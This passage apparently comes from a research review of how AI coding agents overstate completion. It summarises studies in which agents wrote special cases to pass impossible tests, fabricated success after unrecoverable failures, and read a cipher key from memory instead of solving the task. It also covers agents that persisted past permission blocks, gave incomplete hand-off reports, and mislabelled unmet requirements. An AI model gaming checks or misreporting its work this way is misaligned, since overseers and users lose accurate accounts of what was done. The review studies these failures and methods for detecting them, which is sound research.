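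Deliberate shortcuts may be much rarer than overstatement in general. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested 14 combinations of model and agent software on small programming jobs, each with a proper solution and a shortcut that looked finished. In 12 runs each, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and two did so twice. Twelve runs are too few to say much about any one combination, since an agent that did this a fifth of the time would still have a 7% chance of never doing it in 12 runs. But its absence in most of the 14 combinations suggests that the behavior was uncommon on these jobs.

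The finding is compatible with the high rates in the other studies. Parikh counted agents that took a planted shortcut, while Zeng and colleagues counted every failed step an agent reported as complete, including honest mistakes. Zeng and colleagues' tasks also took hours and left far more room for mistakes. Agents in Parikh's study differed more from one another when the user insisted on something the project's documentation contradicted. In six such exchanges, some agents always mentioned the contradiction, while others always went along without mentioning it.

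### Impossible and blocked tasks

In ordinary tasks, a shortcut is hard to tell from a mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed most of the doubt by changing tests so that they contradicted the specification. If the specification requires a function to return 2 and the test requires 3, no correct program can pass. The instructions give the specification priority, so an agent should fail the test and point out the conflict.

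GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks drawn from real software projects and 2.9% of another set made from short programming puzzles. On puzzles whose tests contradicted each other, its pass rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with one that included instructions to stop and explain any flawed test. Letting agents stop and ask for human help also lowered the pass rate for some models. GPT-5's rate on one set of software projects fell from 54% to 9%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

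In November 2026, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the puzzle version with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. For every pass, the agent had written code that treated the faulty test's input as a special case. On a set of 60 tasks, adding one sentence that forbade such special cases cut Sonnet's passes from 22 to 1.

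The agents that took these shortcuts seem to have read the faulty test and written code to satisfy it. Repeated failure did not explain the shortcuts. People tend to lower a goal after missing it, but in 16 of the 55 cases the agent wrote the special case before running any test. When all 55 were compared with 305 runs without such a shortcut, the number of consecutive failed test runs separated the two groups no better than chance.

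The agents also knew what they had done. When Ghosh asked them for a final report, they named the special case in all 55 reports. When not asked for a report, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cases, mostly because they wrote nothing to the user.

Two other studies found agents that recognized their shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agents took one in 681 runs. In 291 of these (42.7%), the agent identified the shortcut in writing but presented it as a successful strategy. *Tmax* (2026) describes a small model that had to break a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program's memory. The model wrote that its solution "cheats" and that it needed to fix this, then reasoned that the instructions did not prohibit reading the key and submitted the solution. As in specification satisficing, the agent found a reading of the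 task that let it keep its plan.

A task can also become impossible partway through. *Failure as a Process* (2026) finds that command-line agents fabricated a success in 26% of failed runs, starting when the run could no longer recover.

When an obstacle is visible, though, agents often continue too long. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable repair tasks and added faults that only someone else could fix, such as files the agent had no permission to change. In 98.6% of runs, the agent gathered enough evidence to know that it needed help, on average within about eight steps. Yet 33.5% of runs continued until they hit a limit, usually 80 steps. In a direct comparison, a tool for handing the problem to a person reduced this share from 34.0% to 6.7%. Agents nearly always named the obstacle in their hand-off reports, but 35.7% of the reports only partly described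 what the agent had finished and checked.

Stopping too early and continuing too long may have the same cause. An agent that works until it sees a sign of success will stop early if its own tests pass, and will keep going even when a permission error makes success clearly impossible.

### Lowered standard or undetected error

An agent has lowered its standard only if it accepted work that it knew fell short or might fall short. The table applies this test to the main findings.

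| Finding | Evidence that the agent recognized the shortfall | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped with time left and listed the gaps | Its own report | Lowered or abandoned target, openly reported |
| Stopped after its own tests passed, but failed hidden tests | Usually none | Undetected error |
| Dismissed a failing test without checking | It saw the failure | Lower standard of proof, though the work was sometimes correct |
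| Planned to build only what the tests could observe | Its written plan | Narrowed target |
| Claimed in a report that incomplete work was complete | Usually none before the user objected | Undetected error in many cases, lowered standard in some |
| Wrote a special case for an impossible test | It named the special case when asked | Knowing departure from the specification to get a passing score |

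The last row is closer to exploiting a scoring flaw than to lowering a target, because the agent gave up the specification but kept the score.

The largest categories are also the hardest to classify. Yang and colleagues compared each claim with the record of the work. That comparison can show that a claim was false, but seldom whether the agent had reason to doubt it. Some of Zeng and colleagues' failed steps fall in between. Claude Fable 5.1's own checking tool flagged 11 problems in one program, and the agent judged them acceptable. A count of completion reports would not distinguish that run from one in which the agent had seen no warning.

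### What training may contribute

Researchers have proposed three explanations based on how developers train these models. The first is that training rewards models for passing checks, so they learn to treat a passed check as the goal. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the most direct test of this, in which researchers deliberately trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. The grader's scores rose while the answers became less accurate.

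That experiment shows that a flawed check can teach a model to exploit it, but it does not show that this is why working agents stop early. Ma and colleagues changed only what agents could check during the task, and leave open whether training produced the agents' response. The model that stole the cipher key had been through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, but *Tmax* does not compare how often the model took shortcuts before and after that training. Chen and colleagues attribute agents' excessive persistence to being trained to complete tasks, but they did not vary the training either.

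According to the second explanation, models get plenty of feedback on whether code runs and little on whether it does what it is meant to do. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had agents manage orders, stock and staff for a fictional company by writing code. One policy was to buy only from American vendors. The agent's code looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the vendor's name, although the database recorded each vendor's country. The program ran without errors, and the system didn't flag the choice of vendors. Agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had solved the task.

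Ivanov and colleagues suggest that such agents have learned to equate code that runs with a finished task, but they did not test this by training models with different feedback. The two models they studied, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old.

Tests can leave the same gap. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to a program whose "flush" command was supposed to send waiting output immediately. A small open model made the program send output after every write but left the command itself broken. The test wrote some text, called the command, and checked only that the output had been sent at some point, so it passed. The model then reported the problem as fixed. This looks like an undetected error, since the only feedback the model received supported its claim.

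The third explanation is that models gain nothing by admitting a shortfall. If a grader gives credit for a confident claim of completion and takes it away for an admitted gap, training will favor the claim. Yang and colleagues consider this plausible but treat it as a hypothesis for future training experiments. It would explain why some agents named their special cases only when asked. But those agents often wrote no final message, so they may have had no occasion to report anything.

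### Training models to confess

OpenAI tried to remove the penalty a model faces for admitting a shortfall. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and its score never affects the reward for the main answer.

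In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model reasoned that exact counts were hard to guarantee and that "We should approximate but may not be exact". It then labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", even where the count was wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement. This record of a lowered standard is unusually complete because it includes the original requirement, the decision to accept less, the misleading answer and the later admission.

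Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all answers. The share of violations it did not confess must be higher. If it broke instructions in 40% of answers, for example, it would have left 11% of the violations unconfessed. In the experiment with the weak grader, confessions became more accurate even as the main answers got worse. By the end, the model confessed nearly every time it had not complied.

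The results show that rewarding honesty separately can produce admissions, which fits the third explanation, but they don't show that other models stay silent because they lack such a reward. Special training isn't always necessary either. Ghosh obtained a full set of admissions by asking for a report, and Wang and Zhang's advisor role revealed accepted shortfalls through a prompt alone. OpenAI describes its work as a small proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it.

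Confessions also depend on the model recognizing its failure. OpenAI found that nearly all the violations the model did not confess involved genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake it had not noticed. A confession would probably not have revealed the wrongly sized elements in Claude Fable 5.1's layout engine, because the engine had passed every public test.
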